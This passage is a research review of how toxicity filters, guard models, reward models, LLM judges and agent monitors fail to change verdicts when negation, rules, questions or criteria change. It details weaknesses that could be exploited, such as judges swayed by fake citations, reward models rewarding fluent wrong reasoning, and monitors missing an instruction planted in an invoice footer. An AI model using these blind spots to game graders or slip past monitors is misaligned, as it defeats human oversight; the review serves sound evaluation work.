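Google's Perspective API scores how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1, and websites use the score to moderate discussions. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues added "not" before the offensive words in a handful of toxic comments, and the scores stayed high. One of the comments told anyone who disagreed about climate change "you are an idiot". When Alexiou and Mertoguno repeated the test in *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), that comment scored 0.95, and the version with "you are not an idiot" scored 0.80. Both count as toxic under their threshold of 0.5. Two small classifiers they trained themselves did no better. Adding "not" lowered the same comment's score from 0.86 to 0.81 on one and raised it from 0.66 to 0.75 on the other.

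Alexiou and Mertoguno then built a larger test from 800 comments in two public datasets. A program found the words that contributed most to each comment's toxicity and inserted "not" before them. Perspective scored 0.3% of the edited comments as non-toxic, or about one comment in each dataset.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The paper describes no human check that the edited comments were harmless, and some clearly weren't. In one, the program negated "scumbags" and "rot" but left a joke about prison rape, so a high score was correct. The comments from 2017 are better evidence, but there are only nine, and "not" doesn't fit naturally into all of them (one is "Screw you trump supporters"). The measurements may also be older than the paper, which appeared in February 2026 but cites web pages last accessed in April 2022.

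Perspective API's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers have also used it as a measuring instrument, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) is about that use. A study that used it to measure the toxicity of a chatbot's answers may have counted some denials of insults as insults.

Alexiou and Mertoguno call these edits attacks, but an attacker would want a hostile comment to pass and gains little by making an insult polite and having it blocked anyway. They cite earlier work by Gröndahl and colleagues in which adding the word "love" was the most effective way to lower hate-speech detectors' scores. Those detectors were oversensitive to a word that changed nothing important, while Perspective's scores hardly changed when a word reversed the meaning.

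### Quoting hate in order to condemn it

HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, groups short statements by the feature they test. Some of its harmless statements negate a hateful claim. Others are counter-speech, which quotes or mentions a hateful statement to condemn it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran the suite on three language models prompted to detect hate speech, and averaged the results over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of the counter-speech that quoted hate, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Error rates were lower on negated hate, at 37% for Llama-3 and 22% for Flan-T5.

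A high error rate on harmless statements doesn't by itself demonstrate excessive invariance, since a model that flags too much in general would also do badly. Llama-3's other results make that explanation unlikely. It wrongly flagged only 8% of neutral statements about a group and 15% of positive ones, and it missed no more than 8% of the hateful statements in any test. So it distinguished hateful statements from neutral mentions of the same people, but it rarely changed its verdict when the writer was quoting a hateful statement to object to it. Mistral also wrongly flagged harmless statements, but it missed 42% of statements that implied something derogatory without saying it.

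Commercial filters have shown similar faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five widely used moderation services. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself), and all missed too much hate expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest. The study found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. That would explain errors in both directions, because a condemnation of racism usually contains such words and a coded insult may not. The test texts were not minimal pairs, so the study gives no flip rate.

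*SafetyPairs* (2025) used minimal pairs of images. It took images that break a given policy and had an editing model change only the feature that makes each one unsafe. This produced more than 1,500 pairs, which people checked by hand. The pairs were consistently harder for guard models with no extra training to classify than the ordinary images in the source dataset.

Comparable negation tests of the text guard models released in 2026 are hard to find. Most of these models are built on language models that would probably understand "you are not an idiot". They may still misjudge quotations, because Llama-3 made far more errors on quotation than on negation.

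### Removing the rule

A guard model that reads a policy should also respond when the policy changes. If the company in the backup example drops its rule requiring a manager's approval, the guard should stop flagging deletions made without that approval.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether models notice a change in the rules. They used conversations from DynaBench, a benchmark that pairs each conversation with a list of rules, about 14 on average and as many as 91. For each conversation that broke a rule, they deleted every rule it broke and kept the others, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% with step-by-step thinking switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained specifically to apply rules written by users, did so in only 36% of cases and kept blocking the other conversations,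 even though they no longer broke any listed rule.

When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, all three models mostly answered "safe". DynaGuard-8B therefore did respond to whether it had a policy, but when it was given a list of rules, its verdict often didn't depend on whether the list included the rule the conversation broke.

Deleting a rule settles the correct verdict only if no remaining rule covers the conversation and the conversation is harmless apart from the deleted rule. The first condition depends on the benchmark's labels being complete. The second fails for a drug recipe, which is still unsafe after the rule against it is deleted, so a guard that keeps flagging it could be justified. This is less of a problem for DynaBench because many of its rules are about house style. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) criticizes DynaBench for including such rules,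 citing "Never use emojis," but they suit a removal test because an emoji is harmless once no rule forbids it.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B also needs some caution. On a version of DynaBench that mixed in shuffled and shortened rule lists, its F1 score (which combines the share of violations a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct) was only 27%, so it was a poor detector of violations. The paper doesn't specify whether a conversation that the model had already labeled safe counts as a flip. If it does, a guard that seldom flags anything would look good. The comparison between the thinking version of Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-8B is more reliable, because their F1 scores were almost equal (55% and 57%) and their flip rates were very different.

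Li and colleagues also used a different dataset to test changing only the order of the rules. DynaGuard-8B gave a consistent verdict 87% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. So the model was too sensitive to the order of the rules as well as too invariant to their content.

### Reversing the rule

Li and colleagues designed a guard, LPG-4B, to avoid these failures. It works through the user's intent and the relevant rules in ten unwritten internal steps, then outputs a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Naming the rule is meant to tie the verdict to it. Li and colleagues don't report a rule-removal flip rate for LPG-4B, but Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues measured one in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (August 2026).

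The test cases come in groups of four, pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one group, a rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant accounts below $1,000 if they are retail and below $5,000 if they are institutional. A twin rule swaps the two limits. Both scenarios describe a dormant account holding $2,500, but the account is retail in one and institutional in the other. Under the original rule, simplified checks are a violation for the retail account and acceptable for the institutional one. Under the twin rule, both verdicts reverse.

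Sadhu and colleagues gave LPG-4B 200 violating cases, each with the rule it broke and four irrelevant rules from other fields. The guard flagged 182 of them. They then edited the list of rules and left the scenario alone:

| Edit to the list of rules | Right verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every rule | Safe | 44.5% |
| Remove only the broken rule | Safe | 44.5% |
| Replace the broken rule with its permissive twin | Safe | 7.1% |
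| Put the same rules in a different order | Unsafe | 7.5% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | Unsafe | 2.7% |

The percentages are shares of the 182 flagged cases, except the reordering figure, which appears to cover all 200. They correspond to 81 flips when the broken rule was removed and 13 when its twin replaced it. Every failure in the first three rows blocks something the policy allows.

The last two rows are controls. Switching to the permissive twin, which reversed what the rule allowed, changed the verdict about as often as shuffling the list did. By the placebo reasoning used earlier for Claude Haiku 4.5, this experiment could not distinguish the effect of the rule's content from noise. LPG-4B gave the correct position of the broken rule 91% to 95% of the time, in the original list and in both controls, but its verdict hardly depended on what that rule allowed. An auditor who saw "unsafe,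 policy 3" and confirmed that policy 3 was the relevant one would be falsely reassured.

Deleting a rule had six times the effect of reversing it. This may be because LPG-4B responds to whether the list contains a rule on the same subject as the scenario. The permissive twin is also about dormant accounts, so it would trigger the same verdict. But this guess doesn't explain why LPG-4B still flagged more than half of the cases when it had no rules at all. It must also have learned some general features of violations.

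Replacing a rule with its permissive twin makes the right verdict clearer than any of the other edits does. When the policy has no rule on the subject, a guard might reasonably apply its own standards or real banking law. With the twin in place, the policy explicitly permits what the bank did, and the other four rules are irrelevant. The verdict requires only a comparison of two numbers, not a judgment. Sadhu and colleagues also checked 45 of the 200 groups by hand and found only a few grammatical errors. The 7.1% is therefore stronger evidence of excessive invariance than the 44.5% or any of the removal rates on DynaBench.

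An earlier version of the experiment used 208 pairs, each combining one scenario with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. A guard model could have passed by judging only by whether the rule sounded permissive, without checking it against the scenario. The groups of four prevent this because each rule and each scenario appears equally often with both verdicts.

On the full set of 800 cases, LPG-4B got all four verdicts right in 1% of groups, compared with the 6.25% expected from tossing a coin for each case. One would expect a below-chance score from a guard that gives the same verdict to most members of a group. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to judge each case with a single word, got no group completely right. When Sadhu and colleagues let the same model reason step by step first, it got 74.4% right on a sample of 40 groups. The sample was small and the reasoning used much more computation,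 but the result shows that a fairly small model can solve the task. The audit found the same weakness in activation probes.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also scored at chance, but only because they never receive the rule. When they make mistakes on regulations, they tend to miss violations. On another set of regulatory cases, four guards of this kind caught only 8% to 22% of violations at their default thresholds. Sadhu and colleagues attribute most of this poor performance to the thresholds, and recalibrating them recovered much of the loss.

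Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed any of this. On DynaBench's test set, Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple model that counts the words in the conversation and never sees the rules. It separated violations from acceptable conversations with an AUROC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). LPG-4B scored 0.68 with the correct rules, 0.69 with rules from an unrelated case and 0.91 with none. It probably did best without rules because it reads at most 1,024 tokens, and a long list of rules pushes out part of the conversation. But the near-identical scores with correct and unrelated rules fit the results of the replacement test.

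### One image under several policies

Image guards face the same problem, because a children's site may forbid a photograph that a medical site allows. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, which tests a guard on the same image under different policies. It has 2,000 test items made from 265 images. Each item comes with seven rules, one for each category of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy, and the guard should block the image if any rule forbids it.

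Three vision-language models described each image by answering factual questions, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied all seven rules to those facts to produce the label, which is the verdict counted as correct. The program can therefore catch an image that breaks some other rule, but it can't correct a mistaken description. People who judged the items without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so some labels are probably wrong or debatable.

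The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, is a form of pair accuracy. The two items in each pair have the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Specialised guards* | | |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
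| ShieldGemma2-4B | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| *General-purpose models* | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with thinking | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |

Every specialised guard did far worse on the pairs than random guessing would, and there is little doubt that the main cause was giving both members the same verdict. GuardReasoner-VL-3B was right on 52% of items but on both members of only 3% of pairs. If it was right on a similar share of the items in those pairs, it must have given both members the same verdict nearly every time. A low score alone doesn't prove this, because a guard also fails a pair if it changes its verdict in the wrong direction. The benchmark also asks which category was violated,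 so some failures may be correct verdicts with the wrong category.

The F1 scores indicate which way each guard errs. About half of the images should be blocked, so a guard that blocked everything would have an F1 of roughly 67. GuardReasoner-VL-3B comes close to that, which suggests that it errs mostly by blocking images the policy allows. Llama Guard 4, with an F1 of 19.6, errs mostly by letting through images the policy forbids. Someone who tested it only by relaxing rules might miss this, because it would usually answer "safe" and be right.

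Larger and newer general-purpose models did better, but even Gemini 3 Flash failed about half of the pairs. Human accuracy of about 89% would imply success on at least 78% of pairs. Thinking also raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score here, from 18.6% to 29.8%, but the two GuardReasoner models did poorly even though they reason before they answer. Song and colleagues trained a guard on matched pairs like these and it reached 72.1%, so small models can learn the task.

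### Newer models given stricter and looser policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* provides the best evidence that newer language models do respond to a policy. It gave five models records of agents' actions, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one covering the same risks. The strict policy might forbid "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". The switch changed 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 35% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy.

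The paper also tests rewrites of the policy that keep its meaning. It concludes that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength", but its numbers don't support that very well. The most disruptive rewrite, which moved the exceptions to the front of the policy, changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the usual variation between repeated calls, compared with 70.5% for the real change. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 6.4% and 32%. The rewrites changed none of GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts beyond the usual variation. These judges separate real changes from cosmetic ones much better than LPG-4B did when its rule was reversed.

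The paper doesn't score these changes against human labels, so it is less clear whether the judges changed the right verdicts. Some verdicts should stay the same, since an agent that emptied a customer's bank account would be unsafe under both the strict and the lenient policy. The benchmark has separate human labels under a strict and a lenient standard, and the study's main sample drew half of its cases from those where the two labels differ. If the 200 cases used for this test kept that balance, and if the human standards match the two policies, roughly half of the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have changed too many, and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few. A judge could also produce these changes by responding to the general tone of a policy, which would not help it when only one rule is reversed.

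*SafePyramid* tests finer distinctions. It pairs 1,000 conversations with policies of about 20 rules each, and models must identify the exact set of rules that a conversation breaks. At the easiest level, the rules are independent. At the next level, some rules make exceptions that waive a violation, and others add conditions that create one. The hardest level restates everything in invented terms so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of safety. Of the 15 models tested (ten frontier language models and five guards), GPT-5.5 did best, finding the exact set in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels.

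The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is relevant to excessive invariance because exceptions and conditions can reverse a verdict while most of the policy stays the same. A guard that misses an exception blocks something the policy allows, and one that misses a condition lets through something it forbids. But these percentages aren't rates of excessive invariance, since one missing or superfluous rule makes the whole answer count as wrong, and a guard that only had to say "safe" or "unsafe" would be right more often.

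## Do reward models and LLM judges respond to the question, the reasoning and the criteria?

Reward models and LLM judges usually respond when the question, the reasoning or the criteria change, but they miss many small edits that ought to change the score. Most of the mathematics reward models in one study became useless when researchers gave them the wrong question, so they must have been using the question. But medical graders often give an answer the same score after someone inserts a dangerous error. The worst figures are for a judge that keeps its verdict when someone reverses a criterion, but they come from a small model and an experiment with weak checks.

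### The question

The same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another, so a reward model's score has to depend on both. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for four mathematics reward models, two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and two models built on Llama-3.1-8B. They kept each worked solution unchanged and deleted the question, swapped it for another problem's question, or replaced its numbers with random ones. On the smaller Skywork model, deleting the question changed the scores least and replacing the numbers changed them most.

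They also measured the effect on a practical task called best-of-N. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the result is the share of picks that are correct. These are the percentages for N = 8, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward model | One solution, no reward model | Question intact | Question deleted | Wrong question |
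|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |

The first Llama model adds 10.4 points with the question, 7.4 without it, and none with the wrong question. The Skywork models add little even with the right question, because a stronger language model wrote their solutions and was already right 64% of the time, so their scores seem to change little under either edit. The larger Skywork model adds only 2.3 points, and the wrong question removes all of them. Differences this small could be partly noise.

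Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that their grasp of the problem matters less than people assume. The deletion test is weak evidence for this, because a worked solution usually reveals the problem. A teacher who had lost the question sheet could still mark "The tank holds 40 litres and loses 5 a minute, so it is empty after 8 minutes", and would still catch an error in the division. The score may therefore stay the same after the question is deleted because the correct score hasn't changed.

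When the question doesn't match the solution, the solution is wrong however well it reads, so a score that stays high is an error. The drop in accuracy in the table's last column, however, is roughly what a good reward model would produce. All eight candidates answer the wrong problem, so a perfect reward model would give them all the same low score and pick one at random. Its accuracy on the original problem would then fall to that of a single solution, which is 24.8% for the Llama rows. The two Llama models came close to that, at 24.0% and 23.2%, but a reward model that gave arbitrary scores would too.

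Changing only the numbers in the question comes closest to a minimal pair. This had its largest effect on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, which is hard to explain if the model ignores the question. But the test doesn't give a flip rate, because Xu and colleagues measured the size of each score change and not its direction, and they included solutions that were already wrong, which should score low with either set of numbers.

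### The steps of a solution

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made similar edits to the question and also edited the reasoning. They tested two process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success at each step, so they took its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they took its lowest step score. GPT-4o wrote the edits. The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

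| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into the steps | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The first two edits preserve the meaning, and nearly all individual scores changed by less than 0.1. Neither model was oversensitive to wording.

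The paper's results for swapped questions are inconsistent. The main text reports that Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly changed, but the averages in the appendix show Qwen's score falling further than Skywork's. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Either the description or the averages must be wrong, so it is unclear which model handles a wrong question better.

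The two accounts agree better on false assumptions. Qwen's scores tended either to fall to zero or to stay the same, while Skywork's usually fell only slightly. Qwen's average fall was 0.78, and a score can't fall by more than 1, so at most 22% of its scores stayed the same, although Tiwari and colleagues stress that many corrupted solutions kept a high score from Qwen.

Some of those unchanged scores may have been right. In the paper's example, the inserted sentence contains an assumption that two numbers, a and b, are both greater than 20, and a statement that the calculation will proceed accordingly. If no later step uses the assumption, the solution still works, and a lenient teacher might ignore the sentence. GPT-4o checked that each false assumption was present. People reviewed only the pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5, so nobody reviewed the pairs with unchanged scores,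 which are the ones that matter for excessive invariance.

Tiwari and colleagues interpret their results to mean that process reward models are mostly "fluency detectors" and do little to verify reasoning. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, given their own table. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet it lowered the score by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork. The two models also failed on different edits, whereas two fluency detectors should fail on the same ones. It seems more likely that each model learned some real checks but not others, partly because their developers trained them for different things. The paper's better evidence for its view comes from training a language model to maximize these scores, which is a harsher test than grading ordinary solutions.

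*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of error. The researchers had GPT-4o insert a specified kind of mistake into correct solutions with human-labelled steps, and they tested 25 models on 6,216 problems. The score combines performance on correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing scores 50. Humans scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model with thinking, both scored 68.8, and the best purpose-built reward model scored 68.2.

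| What is wrong with the solution | Humans | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 50.4 | 68.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 63.8 |
| Statement that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 85.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Rule that doesn't apply in this domain | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
| False statement made with confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 71.8 |
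| Missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| Nothing (another correct solution) | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

The Qwen model's near-chance score on redundant steps is a minor fault, because a redundant step is still correct and most process reward models learn to judge correctness. The low scores for missing conditions are more serious, since a solution that divides by x without ruling out x = 0 is incomplete. An omission may be harder to catch because no sentence in the solution is false.

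Several models called nearly everything correct. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95% of correct steps but flagged only 13% of incorrect ones, so it flagged incorrect steps just 8 percentage points more often than correct ones. Skywork-7B flagged 80% of incorrect steps but also 70% of correct ones, a gap of 10 points. The gap for GPT-4o was 41 points. The correct and incorrect steps were not matched pairs, but gaps of 8 or 10 points suggest that inserting an error seldom changed the verdict.

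Volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the edits correct, so bad edits explain only part of the gap between 68.8 and a perfect score. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

Best-of-N tests wouldn't have revealed these weaknesses. MathShepherd-Mistral-7B scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, but was slightly better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at picking a correct solution out of eight (74.3% against 73.4%). Across the seven reward models compared, the two kinds of score were almost unrelated, partly because the best-of-eight results were so close together. Still, a developer who relied on best-of-eight results would have no warning that a reward model misses faulty steps.

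### One wrong fact in a good answer

LLM judges often have to grade something much longer than a mathematical proof, in which one detail out of dozens is wrong. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital database. He put one error into each of 416 copies and made harmless edits, such as reordering fields, to 60 others. Six open-weight judges read every record separately: Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma.

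The main measure is the share of faulty records that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. It averaged 75 percentage points when the judges had the full record. Most single-value errors were easy to detect, with scores between 83 and 93 points for wrong patients, doses, units and medical codes. Harmless edits had little effect.

Misreported values, where the database returns one laboratory result and the agent reports another, were much harder, at 45 points. A majority vote of the six judges caught only 35% of these cases. Ghafouri read the explanations behind 40 of the "safe" verdicts and found that nine mentioned the contradiction. In those nine cases, better reading wouldn't help, because the judge had already identified the error and approved the record anyway.

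When Ghafouri added the agent's reasoning to the record, the judges' detection of misreported values dropped by 18 points. The reasoning may have made the wrong values more convincing, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The medically trained MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses and the general-purpose Gemma 3 missed none, but nine cases are too few to say much about the difference.

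Written criteria can make such errors easier to miss. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks and used another model to insert a single clinical error into each answer. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and false reassurance about symptoms that needed urgent care. A grading model then scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric. In one example, a hundredfold dose error did not change the score.

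Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench, which uses rubrics that clinicians wrote for each question, had the highest paired AUROC, at 0.599. This measure is the average score when a win for the original answer counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost.

Some ties may be justified. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and 80% of their reviews said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers disagreed most about errors like overconfidence and unnecessary trips to hospital, but agreed strongly about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

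A judge can give the same score to answers that differ in an important way because the rubric doesn't cover the difference. Suppose a rubric has criteria for recommending paracetamol and for telling the patient when to see a doctor, but none for the dose. A judge that applies it correctly should give the same score to an answer that recommends 500 mg and one that recommends 50,000 mg. That verdict is right according to the rubric, but the judge and rubric together are excessively invariant compared with a doctor's opinion.

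Farrow and colleagues conclude that this lack of coverage is the main cause, and their experiments support this. When they removed the criteria that check specific facts from a separate dataset of paired medical answers, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. A stronger judge has little opportunity to penalize an error that no criterion covers, and ties were still the most common outcome when they regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with two newer models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GLM 5.2.

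### Reversing a criterion

When the criterion changes, the verdict on the same answer may have to change too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by reversing one criterion in each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They report that the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs for "Gemma" and 32.2% for "LLaMA".

Those names are easy to misread as two judges. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and a single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded them all. The difference between 16.8% and 32.2% therefore reflects the answers and says nothing about whether one judge is better than another. The full counts are more informative:

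| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One satisfied, the other violated | 168 | 322 |
| Both violated | 824 | 646 |
| Both satisfied | 8 | 31 |

In nearly all the failures, the judge marked an answer as violating both a criterion and its reverse. It almost never marked both as satisfied. A judge that defaults to "violated" would produce this pattern, but so would faulty reversals. Suppose the original criterion is "Advises the patient to see a doctor." If the reverse is "Does not advise the patient to see a doctor," every answer satisfies exactly one of the two. If the reverse is instead "Advises the patient not to see a doctor," an answer that never mentions doctors violates both, and the judge is right to mark both as violated.

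Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the reversals. Bagaria and colleagues inspected them by hand but don't report how many they checked, how many were faulty, or which of these two forms they took. They also didn't reword any criteria without changing the meaning, or repeat any calls to measure noise. The 16.8% and 32.2% could therefore greatly underestimate how often the judge responds correctly.

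Their second experiment is less open to this objection. They kept the criterion and had Mistral-7B write one answer that satisfied it and one that violated it. Over 493 pairs, the judge got both right in 37.7% and both wrong in 17.8%, and it gave the same verdict twice in 44.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, 25% and 50%. Mistral-7B probably didn't write some of the answers as instructed, but the judge still looks weak.

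The same paper shows that a classifier can often predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. This can happen even if the judge takes the answer into account, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Even a perfect judge would usually return "violated" for a criterion that asks for a rare drug interaction. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) takes the result as a sign that the rubric sets the standard, as it should. Its experiments separate the effects of a rubric's content, its formatting, the rule for combining scores and the choice of judge, and content has the largest effect on how strict the grading is. So judges respond to criteria in general, even if they fail on particular ones.

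### Newer judges

Stronger models seem to follow changed criteria better. In the strict-to-lenient policy test from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, nearly every verdict that changed moved in the right direction. But that test changed how strict the policy was, and it is hard to find tests of current frontier judges that reverse a single criterion.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, made a related change by reversing what the scores mean. Their edited rubric keeps the descriptions of quality from a normal five-point scale but reverses the numbers, so that 1 is "excellent" and 5 is the worst score. A judge that follows the rubric must now give an excellent answer a 1, while one that is too invariant will keep giving it a 5.

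To compare the two versions, the researchers converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale as 6 − s and counted exact matches. They also ran the normal rubric twice, because a judge doesn't always agree with itself. The difference between the two rates of agreement is the effect of the reversal. On SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, the results for three of the seven judges were:

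| Judge | Agrees with itself on a repeat | Agrees after the reversal | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |

A judge that completely ignored the new meanings would match only on answers it scored 3, the one number that means the same in both rubrics. All three judges probably matched much more often than that, so they mostly followed the reversal. GPT-5.4 followed it nearly as consistently as it repeated its own scores. On a ten-point scale, its difference rose to 15.5 points, partly because having more possible scores makes an exact match harder. Size alone didn't fix the problem, since the larger Qwen3.5-122B had a greater difference than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

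These figures also count small shifts. A judge that gives an answer a 4 under one rubric and the equivalent of a 5 under the other has changed its score slightly, but it hasn't read the scale backwards. The difference is therefore an upper limit on how often the reversal led judges to keep the old number.

Current judges can also make the opposite error. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that adding fake citations to answers, without changing their substance, changed about 30% of the verdicts of every generative judge tested, including Claude Opus with thinking. A judge may respond to a fake citation in one answer and miss a wrong dose in another, but no one has yet run both tests on the same judges and answers.

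Asking several frontier judges is a limited safeguard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that on RewardBench, a standard set of preference comparisons, frontier judges are more accurate than open-weight ones but tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The average correlation between the errors of frontier judges from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. If the same holds for answers with a single inserted error, approval from three frontier judges is much less reassuring than approval from three independent judges would be.

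## Do agent monitors and activation probes notice what makes an action unsafe?

Some agent monitors notice what makes an action unsafe, but monitors differ greatly. In one test that changed only whether an action was permitted, two guards judged every case correctly and a third approved 72 of 80 forbidden actions. A language model's activations often contain the detail that determines the correct verdict, yet many trained activation probes respond to something that merely accompanies it, such as the topic or a role-play framing.

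### Why the action alone is not enough

An agent's action seldom contains enough information to show whether it is safe, whereas a filter can usually recognize an insult from the insult itself. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount. The payment is unsafe because the user authorized only a review, but no message in the log looks harmful on its own.

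The same payment would be fine if the user had written "and pay it." It would still be unsafe if those words came from the invoice's footer, or if the payment tool also sent the user's bank details to a third party. A monitor therefore has to check the action against the user's request, the source of each instruction and the tool's description.

A monitor can score well on an ordinary benchmark without noticing what makes an action unsafe. On the AgentDojo steps that Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited for superficial cues, a lookup table that memorized the usual label for each tool reached an average accuracy of 92.5% over safe and unsafe steps. Its average accuracy fell to 65.8% on domains it had not covered.

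### Pairs that differ only in a tool's description

Jiao and Anderson took their test pairs from TraceSafe, a benchmark that alters safe logs of tool use to make them unsafe. They kept 180 pairs in which the alteration only removes information from the description of the tool the agent calls. Every message and the final action are byte-for-byte identical in both logs of a pair.

In one pair, a user gives the agent a Twitter username and password so that it can post a summary, and the agent calls the login tool. In the safe version, the tool's description names the two inputs "username" and "password" and explains both. In the unsafe version, the inputs are named "u" and "p" and aren't explained, so the description doesn't indicate which one takes the password.

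The study evaluated three guards: Qwen3Guard-4B and Llama Guard 3 8B, both built for content moderation, and AgentDoG-4B, which is specialized for agent logs. Each guard's score was the difference between its internal scores for the answers "unsafe" and "safe". On the tool-description pairs, all three guards had a rank accuracy at or below chance (0.5). On 258 other pairs, which differed in harmful content, all three exceeded 0.7. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, and the agent refuses in one log and explains how in the other.

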